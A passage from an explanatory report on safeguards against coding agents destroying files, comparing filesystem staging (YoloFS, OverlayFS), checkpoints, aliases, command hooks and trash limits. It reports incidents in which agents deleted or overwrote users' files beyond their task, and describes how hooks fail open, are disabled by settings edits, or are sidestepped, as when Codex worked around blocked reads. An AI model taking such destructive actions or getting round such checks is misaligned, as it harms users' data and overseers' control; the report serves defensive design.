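| Interruptions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Outside the project | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Through a link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half without making it less reliable. Nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS doesn't need to request permission because the user can still reject the changes. Codex interrupted the user just as rarely by allowing writes inside the project, but it doesn't hold them for review, so a wrong deletion there takes effect immediately.

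The researchers counted an interruption only when the agent couldn't continue without the user, so they didn't count the review before a commit. A user who reviewed each of these short tasks separately would make up to 1.4 decisions per task, more than with plain Claude Code. Holding changes until review therefore reduces the number of decisions only if one review covers a long series of commands, as it would in most working sessions.

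The baseline was also higher because the researchers told all agents to use shell commands, which Claude Code asks about more often than file reads. They also tested version 2.1.45, before auto mode became the default, which raised the baseline further. For someone using auto mode, the main benefit of YoloFS would be the chance to reject a change that the classifier allowed.

### The cost in speed

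Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, on a server with a solid-state disk. YoloFS read and wrote a staged 1 GB file at speeds within 2% of Ext4's. They then replayed a series of changes to the Linux kernel, with searches, edits, rebuilds and Git commits. YoloFS matched Ext4 until the end, when it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files to the real disk.

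The test of the 1 GB file used a copy already in the store. Opening a large real file for writing takes longer the first time, because YoloFS copies the whole file even if the agent changes only one byte. This hardly matters for source code, but it could for a 200 GB disk image or database file.

### Staging with OverlayFS

Linux already includes a filesystem, OverlayFS, that can stage changes. It combines a read-only lower layer, which can be the user's real files, with an upper layer that receives every change. When a program deletes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS hides the file by adding a marker to the upper layer.

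Renaming can require copying a lot of data in this design. According to Linux kernel documentation, when a program tries to rename a folder from the lower layer, OverlayFS by default returns the error normally given for moves between disks. `mv` then copies the whole folder, which in the earlier example would mean copying 40 GB to change one name. An optional setting avoids this for folders, but renaming a single large file still copies its contents.

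The upper layer also records only the combined result of all commands. To make it possible to return to the state after a particular command, a program has to freeze the layer at that point and put a new one on top, and each extra layer can slow down file lookups. In the researchers' test, OverlayFS failed at about 50 such snapshots, while YoloFS handled hundreds without slowing down. In the kernel test, OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS.

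Neither limitation matters much when trying out one suspicious script. binpash's *try*, which won a best paper award at the 2026 OSDI conference on computer systems, runs a command on OverlayFS, shows its effects and lets the user decide whether to commit them. A user who wants to know what `cleanup.py` will delete can run `try python3 cleanup.py` and see which paths it deletes in a real run.

jai's *FAQ* describes a Stanford tool that uses OverlayFS for whole agent sessions. In its default mode, an agent can change the working directory directly, while changes to the rest of the home directory go to a separate folder. An agent that fixes a website therefore can't delete the family photos, but it can still destroy the website. There is also no commit command. To keep a change outside the working directory, the user has to copy it back by hand.

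AgentFS, an open-source filesystem for agents, also protects the working directory. Turso documents a command that overlays the current folder and writes all changes to a separate layer in a database, leaving the original files untouched.

### Git, checkpoints and OpenDev's undo

Most coding agents work inside a Git project, but Git saves only the files that someone has told it to track. Programmers usually exclude `.env` and other files with passwords, as well as very large files, and often nobody can recreate these. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete. YoloFS holds changes to that folder for review too, so a user can undo even a `git reset --hard`.

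Claude Code has its own snapshots, called checkpoints. It creates one for each user prompt and, according to Anthropic, keeps file snapshots for the latest 100 in a session. It deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both with the `/rewind` command.

These checkpoints record only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, not files that a shell command deletes, moves or overwrites. Claude Code has no built-in tool for deleting files, so the user usually can't rewind a deletion. Anthropic says a rewind normally doesn't undo in-place edits made with `sed -i` either.

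Claude Code also doesn't restore most edits by subagents, which are agents that the main one starts for part of a task. It skips symbolic links and files with more than one name. Until version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links, so it could damage a file elsewhere. Checkpoints are useful for undoing a bad series of edits, but Anthropic doesn't consider them a replacement for version control.

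OpenDev, the coding agent with a one-command undo, comes closer to full coverage of the project. Its operation log has the same gap as Claude Code's checkpoints, but *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes a hidden "shadow" Git repository that fills it. After each step that modifies files, OpenDev adds the project's current contents to this repository and saves an identifier for that state. To undo a step, it compares the project with the saved state and restores the files that differ, so it also detects changes made by shell commands and build programs. The shadow repository is outside the project folder, so deleting the project leaves it intact.

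These snapshots cover only the project folder and leave out whatever the project's own Git settings exclude, so the paper's claim that they make all filesystem changes reversible is too strong. If an agent overwrites an excluded `.env` file with a shell command, neither the log nor the shadow repository has the old version. A scheduled cleanup also removes unused data after seven days, so snapshots probably don't last much longer than that.

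A shadow repository gives a programmer with a well-kept Git project much of the benefit of YoloFS, and it runs on any operating system. But it saves copies of files that the agent has already changed, so anything it doesn't copy is lost. YoloFS protects those files by default because it leaves the originals unchanged until the commit.

### Installing a kernel component

YoloFS includes a module of about 2,700 lines that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Installing it requires administrator rights, which many people don't have on a work computer, and a bug in kernel code can crash the machine. The module supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, the standard versions in two releases of Ubuntu. It wouldn't have helped Davidov, whose family photos were on a Mac, or the developer who lost live files on Windows.

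Linux is unlikely to include such a filesystem by default any time soon. *Adding New Filesystems*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls accepting a new filesystem a long-term commitment and asks for named maintainers and lasting support.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem that gives each agent a separate branch of the files, which the agent can commit or discard. BranchFS has a standalone mode that requires no changes to the kernel. When an agent commits one branch, BranchFS invalidates the others that started from the same parent, so several agents can try different solutions and only one takes effect.

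This design is slow because an ordinary program has to handle each file request. Zhong and colleagues found that BranchFS took more than 20 times as long as the other filesystems for operations such as renaming and listing files. It added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug. Zhong and colleagues developed a competing system, but the delay is large enough that a fairer test would probably still show a problem.

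On a Mac, *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent its own copy of the project, using a feature of Apple's filesystem that lets copies share disk space until one changes. The agent can take snapshots and roll back without asking, but it needs approval to commit. The approach is fast and needs no new filesystem. However, copying the project doesn't protect the rest of the disk, and it protects the original only if something also prevents the agent from opening the original at its old path.

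### One review at the end

Staging replaces many small approval requests with one large review. After a long session, the user may face a diff with hundreds of files when the work seems finished and committing it is easiest. Approval fatigue could then lead the user to carelessly approve all the changes at once.

Zhong and colleagues expect the agent to remove most mistakes before the user sees them, as it did in 8 of the 11 tasks. They also argue that people make better decisions when they see actual changes. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, so they may pay more attention to an occasional question about a whole piece of work. But a plan is much shorter than a diff. Both YoloFS experiments used a program in place of the user, and nobody has measured how often people catch a harmful deletion in a long list of staged changes.

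A user can make the review easier by committing after each finished task instead of at the end of the day. This also makes the staged version of a file less likely to conflict with the user's own later edits. *Aegis OS* merges the two versions when it commits, while Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other systems.

Waiting also has a practical drawback because programs outside the agent's environment still read the old files. If the user has the website open in a browser, it won't show the agent's changes until the commit.

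### Damage that looks like part of the job

In the three tasks that Claude didn't repair, the damage was a plausible result of the request. No summary of effects can show that the old `.env` file held the only copy of a password, because that depends on what the user has saved elsewhere.

Staging at least keeps the old file until someone with that knowledge has reviewed the change. Listing deletions and overwritten settings first, especially for files that Git doesn't track, could make the review easier. The agent could also be told to ask about any change to an existing settings file. That might have caught two of the three cases, though it would also lead to some unnecessary questions during ordinary installations.

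### Effects outside the filesystem

YoloFS can't take back an email or a payment. Zhong and colleagues treat protecting such services as a separate problem, but suggest that other systems could follow the same principles: show the effect, make it reversible where possible and ask first where it isn't. Path rules help prevent leaks by stopping a program from reading a secret, but once the user has allowed the read, YoloFS can't control where the program sends the data. Similarly, *try* allows all network calls, so its documentation warns against using it for commands people don't trust.

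Some changes to local data also bypass staging. If an agent deletes a table through a database server that was already running, the server changes its own files outside the agent's environment. The deletion wouldn't appear in the review, and aborting the session wouldn't restore the table.

Aborting a session can create an inconsistency if the session has had effects elsewhere. Suppose an agent edits a program, commits the edit to Git and uploads it to a shared repository. If the user then aborts the YoloFS session, the local project returns to its old state, but the shared repository still has the new version, and colleagues may already have downloaded it. Uploads therefore need their own confirmation, ideally after the user has reviewed the staged files.

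## Does the wrapper see every destructive operation?

YoloFS needs a kernel module and administrator rights, whereas most people can set up a hook or a replacement for `rm` in a few minutes. Developers of these light wrappers think a few common commands cause most accidental losses. An introduction to *dcg*, a hook that blocks destructive commands, lists four typical slips, all involving `rm` or one of three Git commands: an agent deletes the source folder while clearing build artefacts, discards uncommitted work by resetting to the last commit, discards all changes to resolve a merge conflict, or permanently deletes untracked files. Similarly, version 0.9.8 of *omamori* doesn't try to detect deletions inside Python and similar programs, because its developer had found "zero real-world incidents in target tools."

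Critics reply that no list of commands can be complete. Zhong and colleagues counted the default rules for shell commands in several harnesses and found 120 in Codex, spread over about 4,700 lines of code, and 122 in VS Code Copilot, over about 5,600. Filters of this kind still failed in 52 of the 290 reports.

### Coverage layer by layer

An agent can remove a folder in several ordinary ways without trying to get around a safeguard. The table compares how the layers handle four of them.

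| Layer | Agent runs `rm -rf drafts` | Saved shell script calls `rm` | Saved Python script deletes files | Built-in tool overwrites a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | If the model complies | If the model complies | If the model complies | If the model complies |
| Shell alias | If the harness loads it | No | No | No |
| Replaced command | Yes | Yes, if called by name | No | No |
| Hook on the command text | Yes | Usually no | Usually no | Only if set up for that tool |
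| Built-in tool policy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Filesystem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs inside it |

Of the lightweight safeguards, an instruction covers the most operations but is the least strictly enforced. A policy built into a tool is enforced more strictly, but only on operations that go through that tool. Claude Code's edit tool, for example, has to find the old text in the file exactly as the model wrote it, and Anthropic states that an edit fails if the text matches in several places and the model hasn't asked to replace them all. These checks prevent some careless edits, but they don't apply when the agent changes the same file with a shell command.

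### Why an alias protects a person better than an agent

`alias rm='trash'` is standard advice for people who work in a terminal. Opening a terminal window starts an interactive shell, which reads the alias from a startup file such as `~/.zshrc` and then runs `trash` whenever the person types `rm` as a command. The alias typically doesn't apply to an agent's commands, because the harness passes them to a new shell with the `-c` option, which runs the text it receives and exits. This shell is non-interactive, so zsh doesn't read `~/.zshrc`, and Bash doesn't expand aliases by default even if something has defined them.

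In *Why alias rm=trash Cannot Stop an AI Agent from rm -rf*, Koutian Wu describes testing shell aliases on a Mac in July 2026. A zsh shell started with `-c` listed two built-in aliases and none of Wu's own. In Bash, alias expansion was off. Wu concluded that an alias is invisible to agents such as Codex and Claude Code.

That conclusion is too broad, because Wu tested plain shells and some harnesses load the user's aliases. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads the user's startup file at the start of a session and applies its aliases and functions to every Bash command, so an alias in `~/.zshrc` should work there. Bolin's *POSIX unification and snapshot sessions* describes a similar change to Codex, made because aliases had been missing. Codex saves a snapshot of the user's interactive shell and loads it before each command. Pi, another coding agent, leaves aliases off unless the user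 adds a setting given in Pi's *Shell Aliases*. A user can check whether an `rm` alias is active by having the agent run `type rm`, which shows what `rm` would run without deleting anything.

Even a working alias covers only commands that the agent gives to the shell directly. A shell script starts its own shell, where `rm` is the ordinary `rm` again. Wu covered more by putting substitutes for `rm` and `unlink` on the search path, the list of folders where the shell looks for programs. Programs normally pass this list to the programs they start, so a script that calls `rm` by name gets the substitute too. Wu set the path in `~/.zshenv`, which zsh reads in both modes.

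### A hook and 39 made-up commands

Wu relies mainly on a Python hook that Claude Code runs before each shell command. The hook checks the command's text for deletion commands, destructive Git options and calls to deletion functions in several programming languages. Wu tested it with 39 synthetic inputs in the format that Claude Code sends to hooks, and checked that it denied the 25 it should deny and allowed the other 14.

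Some of the inputs were pairs of similar commands with different effects. `git reset HEAD~1` undoes a commit but leaves the files alone, so the hook should allow it, while the same command with `--hard` discards changes. `npm rm lodash` removes a software package from a project and is unrelated to the `rm` that deletes files. Wu also tried the hook in a live session. The agent tried to run `rm` on a throwaway file, the hook denied the call, and the file was still there afterwards.

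This is a sensible check that the rules do what their author intended, but the same person chose the rules and the cases. Even if the 25 dangerous inputs had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score wouldn't rule out a fairly high miss rate, because a hook that misses 11% of dangerous commands would still catch all 25 about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Newer hooks parse commands more thoroughly. Emanuel and Gordon's *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, the documentation for one such hook, describes how it searches a command for signs of embedded code, such as a line of Python, then extracts that code and analyses its structure for destructive calls, all in a few milliseconds. These checks miss code that the agent has saved to a file, because the command line then contains only the file name.

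### The cleanup script that followed junctions

In September 2026, a saved script of this kind deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files on Windows. The developer had asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. TechRadar reports that the agent was supposed to work only on copies. Ten repairs went well, but the last needed a fresh "mirror", a copy of the working environment for testing. The project's own `build_mirror.py` couldn't refresh the old mirror in place, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, so the agent wrote its own cleanup script.

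The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. In the account of a Czech news site, volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the script was written in Python and avoided symbolic links, but a Windows junction is a different kind of link. TechRadar describes the fault differently: the script protected the junction folders themselves but not the folders below them. A small example, with invented names, follows the Czech version:

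```
mirror\notes.txt                  an ordinary file
mirror\prices  ->  live\prices    a junction
live\prices\2019.csv              a working file
```

The script tests whether `mirror\prices` is a symbolic link. The result is negative, so the script opens it like any other folder and deletes `mirror\prices\2019.csv`. Windows follows the junction, so this removes `live\prices\2019.csv`. Every path the script handles begins with `mirror`, so a check that compares the text of each path with the permitted folder would approve them all.

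The script removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, which left no time for anyone to notice and stop it. It also deleted the `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders of the local Git repository. Git's index still listed 7,221 paths, but the contents were gone. The developer admitted not using GitHub properly, and a recent copy there would have saved much of the work. All of these details come from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, so the exact fault in the script is hard to check.

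A standing instruction to use the trash could have prevented the loss, but a substitute for `rm` could not, because it doesn't intercept deletions made by a Python script. If the model had followed such an instruction, it could have moved the whole mirror to the trash with a single rename, which moves the junctions without following them.

A dry run would have had to be built into the script. Each path in its list would have looked correct as the script built it, so only the length of the list or the files' real locations would have revealed the mistake.

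Confirmation at the hook would probably have failed, because the prompt would have shown a command that runs a script to delete the old mirror, which the developer wanted gone. Anyone who opened the script would have found a check for links, which might have reassured them. A useful prompt would have needed the list of real locations from a dry run.

Staging in the filesystem would have kept the live files and Git's data until the review, where tens of thousands of deletions outside the mirror would have been easy to notice. YoloFS doesn't run on Windows, but the developer could have used a simpler filesystem safeguard there by running the agent under a separate account with permission to read the live files but not to change or delete them. Windows would then have enforced the instruction to leave the originals alone, whichever path the script used.

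Omamori's developer had not found this kind of incident in any tool that omamori supports. Claude Code is one of those tools, although omamori runs only on Macs.

### False alarms

A filter can also block harmless commands because they resemble dangerous ones. A hook that rejects any line containing `rm -rf` would stop an agent from searching a manual for that phrase. dcg distinguishes code that will run from text that is only data, so it allows `grep "rm -rf" README.md` and blocks `rm -rf ./src`. Wu's own hook couldn't do this reliably, and Wu later installed dcg in front of it.

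Even a low rate of false alarms adds up because agents run so many commands. Suppose an agent makes 500 tool calls a day and a filter wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, the rate Anthropic reported for its classifier in March. That makes two false alarms a day. If the agent attempts something destructive once every 60 working days, the user gets 120 false alarms for each real alarm. The 14 harmless inputs in Wu's test are far too few to show whether a command filter does better.

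The worst outcome is that the user turns the safeguard off. In a case Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A narrow exception would have been safer. dcg users can allow one blocked command with a short code, permanently allow a particular rule or command, or remove the hook. The code works as a safeguard only if a person enters it.

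Some false alarms do little harm. The documentation for *omamori* describes how Codex tried to read its own configuration file in April 2026 while logging in to Notion, a note-taking service. omamori blocked the reads, then blocked Codex's attempt to query omamori for the commands it would permit. Codex read the login command's help text and completed the login in a browser. The developer presents this as a success, and no protection failed, but Codex was doing a legitimate task and the blocked reads wouldn't have destroyed anything.

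If a wrapper moves files to the trash instead of refusing the command, its developer can write much broader rules, because the user may never notice a false alarm.

### Hooks that fail open

When a safeguard breaks, it can fail open, which lets the operation run, or fail closed, which blocks it. Claude Code's hooks normally fail open. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can block a call by exiting with code 2. If it exits with code 1, the usual Unix exit code for failure, or can't start because its path is mistyped, the user typically sees an error notice and the hook doesn't stop the call. A hook that reaches its time limit, ten minutes by default, doesn't block the call either. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `block` for such cases.

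A hook that isn't registered for the right tool never starts and produces no error, so it is harder to notice than a hook that fails with one. On Windows, Claude Code has a PowerShell tool alongside Bash, and a hook registered only for `Bash` doesn't check PowerShell commands. Anthropic therefore shows Windows users how to register a hook for both. A pattern meant to cover all of an MCP server's tools must end in `.*`; otherwise it matches none of them. Cloud sessions don't read the user's personal settings file, so a hook for those sessions belongs in the project's settings.

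*omamori* looks at a tool call's arguments instead of relying on the tool's name. If a tool has a `command` argument, omamori checks the command even if a new version of the harness has renamed the tool. When it recognises none of the arguments, it allows the call and logs it for the user to review. The log also includes harmless calls, such as Claude Code's file searches, which make the few important entries harder to spot.

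Rampart is a guard that consults a separate policy service. Its *Threat model* gives the best reason for failing open, which is that users would be locked out of their own machines if every command failed whenever that service was down. According to the same document, Rampart covers OpenClaw's file tools by patching OpenClaw's code, and each OpenClaw upgrade removes the patch without warning. The file tools then bypass every policy until the user runs the setup again.

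A hook with a broken configuration file can also fall back to safe default rules, as *cc-safety-net* (kenryu, 2026) describes, so the agent can keep working with some protection. When that isn't possible, a hook should fail closed if nobody is watching the agent, since an unfinished job is easier to fix than a missing folder. Wu's live test with a throwaway file is also worth repeating after each update of the harness or the wrapper.

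### Accidental edits to the wrapper's settings

An agent can also switch off a wrapper by mistake while editing a settings file. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that corrupted a settings file while installing an MCP server and then deleted the file, erasing every other server's configuration and access tokens. Claude Code stores hooks in a similar file and normally applies changes to it right away. If an agent rewrote that file to add an unrelated option and left out the hook section, the protection could disappear mid-session.

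*omamori* stops the agent's file tools from changing *omamori*'s own files or Claude Code's `settings.json`. It ignores any setting in its configuration file that would turn off one of its seven built-in rules, and a status command checks whether anything has altered its hooks. Its developer assumes an agent might deliberately attack these files, but the same measures also protect against careless edits.

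Claude Code also has managed settings, which an administrator controls. According to Anthropic, user and project settings can't disable hooks defined there. Someone with administrator rights on their own computer could put the deletion hook there so that the agent can't change or disable it, if the agent runs under an ordinary account. YoloFS would hold an agent's edit to a settings file for review like any other change.

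### What share of losses could interception stop?

In Zhong and colleagues' figures, deletions account for 47% of the cases that didn't involve leaked secrets, and writes account for the rest. A wrapper that intercepts only deletions could therefore have prevented at most about half of the damage to files. Tools such as dcg and omamori could prevent more because they also intercept Git commands that overwrite files, and a hook that checks the built-in write tools could prevent more still.

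The study doesn't break the deletions down into direct commands, saved scripts and other programs, so it is unknown how far below this ceiling the light wrappers fall. A hook or a replacement `rm` could easily have detected the plain `rm -rf` that erased a Mac's home directory in December 2025. A replacement `rm` might also have sent Davidov's family photos to the trash, but a hook that read only the command used to start the deletion script would not have helped. Neither would have saved the files behind the junctions or the `.env` file that Cline overwrote.

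The package page for kenryu's hook shows about 148,000 downloads a month, but nobody has reported how many losses those users had before and after installing it. The 290 reports are public, so a researcher could sort the deletions by how the agent carried them out, recreate each one in a disposable container and test whether the main wrappers block it. That would give the first estimate of how many publicly reported losses a simple wrapper would have prevented.

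The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. kenryu states that the hook is not a sandbox, and the documentation for *omamori* recommends using a sandbox alongside it. A light wrapper is worth installing just to catch a plain `rm -rf`, but irreplaceable files need protection that also works when a script deletes them, such as an account without write access or a backup that the agent can't reach.

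## What happens when the operation is large?

A wrapper that intercepts a deletion still has to keep the files somewhere or show someone what will be deleted. Using the trash gets harder mainly as the total size of the files grows, while previews and prompts get harder to use as the number of files grows. The home directory that Guillemot lost held 700 GB, and the script that followed Windows junctions deleted 55,550 files.

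### Moving 700 GB to the trash

Trashing a folder within one volume only renames it, so a large folder takes almost no longer than a small one. A reply on a KDE mailing list, *controlling location of trash on per-filesystem basis?*, gives this speed as the main reason the KDE desktop puts a trash directory on the same filesystem as the file.

The rename also frees no space, because the data still has a name, now inside the trash.

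If the trash is on another volume, the program has to copy every byte. At 200 MB per second, 700 GB takes almost an hour:

700,000 MB ÷ 200 MB per second = 3,500 seconds, or about 58 minutes

Many small files would take longer to copy, because the program has to create each one separately. The other volume needs 700 GB free, and the wrapper must keep the original until the copy is complete. Comparing the copy with the original afterwards could take about as long as the copying did.

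An agent's command may time out before an hour-long copy to the trash finishes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* lists timeouts among the safeguards for OpenDev's tools. A timeout halfway through would leave a partial copy in the trash, which is harmless while the original exists, but an agent that receives an error may try plain `rm` next. To find out in advance whether it needs to copy, a wrapper can try a rename first. The rename call returns the error EXDEV when the two locations are on different devices (Larsson, 2004, *Trash spec 0.4*). If the wrapper gets that error, it can check the free space and ask the user before it copies anything.

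Ramendik and colleagues call copying to the home trash a "failsafe" method, because it works for files anywhere and can't fill up any disk except the one with the home directory. But they also let programs refuse to trash files from network and removable disks. Copying can also change a file's owner. If the user trashes a colleague's file from a shared disk, the copy will belong to the user, so restoring it doesn't fully undo the deletion.

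### When Windows deletes permanently

Windows keeps a Recycle Bin on each drive and caps its size. The default is usually about 5% of the drive, or 50 GB on a 1 TB disk, according to MajorGeeks' *How to Fix 'This File is Too Big to Recycle'*. At 5%, a drive would need to be 14 TB for its bin to hold Guillemot's home directory. If a file or folder is larger than the cap, Windows asks whether to delete it permanently, according to the Windows 11 Forum tutorial *Change Maximum Size for Recycle Bin in Windows 11*.

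According to Ask Leo!'s *Why Aren’t Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?*, network drives and USB sticks typically have no bin, while external drives vary. Whether a deleted folder goes to the bin therefore depends on where it is stored.

| Location of the folder | Linux desktop trash | Windows Recycle Bin |
|---|---|---|
| Same volume as the home trash | Quick rename | Kept if it fits under the cap |
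| Second internal disk | Quick rename if that disk has its own trash, otherwise a copy or a refusal | Kept if it fits under that drive's cap |
| USB stick | Same as for a second disk | Usually permanent deletion |
| Network drive | Often a copy or a refusal | Usually permanent deletion |

A Windows wrapper should check the drive and the item's size before it starts. If the item won't fit in the Recycle Bin and nobody is there to answer the warning, the wrapper should leave the item alone.

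The cap can also endanger files that the agent never touched. When the bin is full, Windows permanently deletes older items to make room, according to the same tutorial. Suppose a 50 GB bin holds 10 GB of photos that the user threw away and might want back. If an agent then trashes 45 GB of build output, Windows erases at least 5 GB of the photos.

Windows may not always enforce the cap this way. In the forum thread *windows 10 recycle bin not deleting files when maximum size is exceeded*, an anonymous user reports setting a cap of 20,752 MB and ending up with 32.6 GB in the bin. Deleting all ten files together produced the "too big" warning, but deleting them in smaller groups did not, and Windows removed nothing to make room. One user's test is weak evidence, but it is a reason for a wrapper to confirm that an item has reached the bin instead of relying on the documented behaviour.

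### When the task is to free disk space

Suppose a laptop has 20 GB free and its owner asks an agent to free another 100 GB. The agent moves 100 GB of old video to the trash and finds that the disk still has only 20 GB free. The obvious next step is to empty the trash. If the agent does, the videos and everything else in the trash are gone, just as if it had used `rm`. Ramendik and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some people store important documents in the trash.

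The task can't succeed on that disk until someone gives up the ability to restore the files, and developers can only choose who decides to do that and when.

A quota limits how much space the trash may use. Developers of the Trinity Desktop noted in a list of planned features that a maximum size means automatically deleting the oldest files. This keeps the disk from filling up, but the user doesn't choose which files are deleted. *Trash spec* (Faure, 2013) explains that to enforce a quota, a program has to know the total size of the trash each time it adds something, and that going through every trashed folder to find out is slow. Version 1.0 of the trash specification therefore added a small file that stores the size of each trashed folder, so the program can add up the stored sizes and measure only new folders. It still has to go through a newly trashed folder of 50,000 files once to measure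 it, even though moving the folder took a single rename.

A retention period makes it easier to predict how long trashed files will stay recoverable, but harder to predict how much disk space they will use. Under a 30-day rule, an agent that trashes 10 GB of build output a day will accumulate 300 GB in the trash. The rule also doesn't free space right away when the disk is full, unless the wrapper shortens the period and erases recent files early.

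Letting only the user empty the trash gives the best protection, but it adds a delay. The agent can move the videos to the trash and report that erasing them would free 100 GB. The user then erases only those videos and keeps the rest of the trash. If the user is asleep, a job that needs the space has to wait.

For an unattended job, it is better to move the files to another disk. This is slow because the data must be copied, but the copy lets the original disk regain the space while the files remain recoverable. At 200 MB per second, moving 100 GB takes a little over eight minutes. If there is no second disk, the agent could erase build artefacts that it can regenerate and leave everything else for the user.

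### Lists too long to read

Asking a person to approve a list too long to read is only a formality. A preview of the Windows cleanup would have listed 55,550 paths, which would have filled 1,111 screens on a terminal that shows 50 lines at a time and taken more than 15 hours to read at one path per second.

An agent may not see the whole list either, because tool safeguards such as OpenDev's can truncate long output. If the part it sees shows ordinary temporary files, the agent could reasonably conclude that the rest is similar.

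The program should instead produce a summary while it goes through the files. The most useful figures are the number of files, their total size, the folders that contain most of them and the number of files with no other copy. For the Windows case, with the folder names from the earlier example and the counts that TechRadar reported, part of it might look like this:

```
Delete 55,550 files?      Expected from the task: about 7,300
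  mirror      7,332
  live       48,218       OUTSIDE mirror, reached through junctions
Also on the list: Git's stored history for live
```

A person could read this in a few seconds. The program has to group the files by their real locations, because otherwise every path would begin with `mirror`.

Finding files with no other copy is the hardest part. A program might count a file as safe because Git has a saved version, but here the script deleted Git's stored history along with the files. Only copies outside the affected folders should count, preferably on another machine. The program has to read both versions in full to prove that a backup matches, which takes another hour or so for 700 GB. Comparing sizes and modification dates is much faster but can miss a damaged copy.

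Any summary can also hide a single valuable file among thousands of worthless ones. If a folder of 50,000 files contains the only copy of a thesis chapter, that file barely changes the total count or size. A random sample of 100 files shown to the user would have only a 0.2% chance of including the chapter. Even if 500 of the files were valuable, the sample would miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The program therefore needs rules that pick out unusual files, such as documents the user edited recently or files that exist nowhere else.

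### Limits and batches

A program can compare the summary with a limit and involve a person only when the operation exceeds it. The limit should be based on the task and set before the agent sees the list. If the old mirror should contain about 7,300 files, a limit of 8,000 leaves some room for error and would have stopped the Windows cleanup before it deleted anything.

A limit offers less protection if the program checks it only while deleting. The Windows script removed an average of 539 files per second, so it would have reached 8,000 in about 15 seconds. By then it would have deleted at least 668 live files, and probably more, depending on when it reached the junctions.

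Both the number of files and their total size need limits, because a 300 GB disk image is one file and 50,000 source files may take up less than 1 GB. The program also has to count the files inside each folder, or moving an entire home directory to the trash would count as one item.

An agent that works in small steps can exceed a limit without noticing. Ten deletions of 900 files each would remove 9,000 files without triggering a limit of 1,000 per command. The forum user's Recycle Bin appeared to have this weakness, since Windows compared each deletion with the cap without counting what was already in the bin. A wrapper can prevent this by keeping a running total for the whole session.

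A low fixed limit would produce frequent false alarms, because coding agents routinely delete `node_modules` folders, and a single one can contain tens of thousands of files. A wrapper can set a higher limit for known artefacts, but this again relies on guessing which files are replaceable.

Whether splitting a large deletion into batches makes it safer depends on who checks the batches. With batches of 1,000, the Windows cleanup would have produced 56 approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands.

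A small trial batch with an automatic check should work better. The program could delete one subfolder of the mirror, then count the files in the live project and stop if there are fewer than before. This requires no human review, and it would have limited the loss to one subfolder even if the developer had not known that junctions existed.

Stopping between batches leaves a job half done. This does little harm in a cleanup, because the remaining clutter can wait. But if an agent is reorganising a website whose pages link to one another, a half-finished move can break the site. Staging suits such changes better, because the user can accept or reject the whole set.

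### Snapshots of large folders

The more data a snapshot copies, the more time and disk space it takes. A full copy duplicates the whole folder each time. Many modern filesystems use copy-on-write, in which a new snapshot shares all its data with the live files. When a program changes some of that data, the filesystem writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot.

Some systems, such as YoloFS, copy the whole file the first time it changes, while others copy only the blocks (small sections of a file) that change. The difference matters for very large files. The table assumes a 700 GB folder that includes one 200 GB database file, and a copying speed of 200 MB per second.

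| Method | Copied to save the current state | Copied when an agent then changes 1 MB of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 700 GB, 58 minutes | Nothing until the next snapshot, which copies 700 GB again |
| Copy-on-write by file | Almost nothing | 200 GB, 17 minutes |
| Copy-on-write by block | Almost nothing | About 1 MB |

Copy-on-write by block makes it practical for a harness to take a snapshot before every command. Ten full copies would take up 7 TB, whereas ten snapshots with 5 GB of changes between each would need about 50 GB. A full copy has the important advantage that it can be on another disk. A copy-on-write snapshot shares its data with the live files, so a disk failure destroys both.

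Copy-on-write has the same problem as the trash when the disk is full. The filesystem can't reuse a deleted file's space as long as a snapshot refers to the file. Staging also delays the release of space until the commit. YoloFS can stage the deletion or renaming of a huge folder without copying it, but the real folder stays on the disk. If an agent on a laptop with 20 GB free deletes 100 GB of old data and then tries to download 80 GB in the same session, the download will fail unless the user commits the deletion first.

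### How far back undo reaches

Every undo system eventually discards old data, and a busy agent makes this happen sooner. A 50 GB trash would take 100 days to fill if a person threw away 0.5 GB a day, but only five days if an agent threw away 10 GB a day. In the agent's case, the system could not keep files for a promised 30 days unless the trash could grow beyond its quota.

Limits on the number of saved operations have a similar effect. A log that keeps only the latest 100 operations may be enough for a user who is watching, but if an agent makes one bad edit and then changes 500 other files before the user returns, the log no longer contains the bad edit. Claude Code's checkpoints avoid part of this problem by counting user prompts rather than individual edits, since a single prompt can cover hundreds of edits.

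A wrapper can let users undo older changes by keeping build artefacts and the user's own files in separate stores, each with its own quota, so that compiled code never pushes out last month's photos. It could also keep only one snapshot per day, which extends the history but loses any work that an agent created and destroyed within the same day.

### The lost edit of a television series

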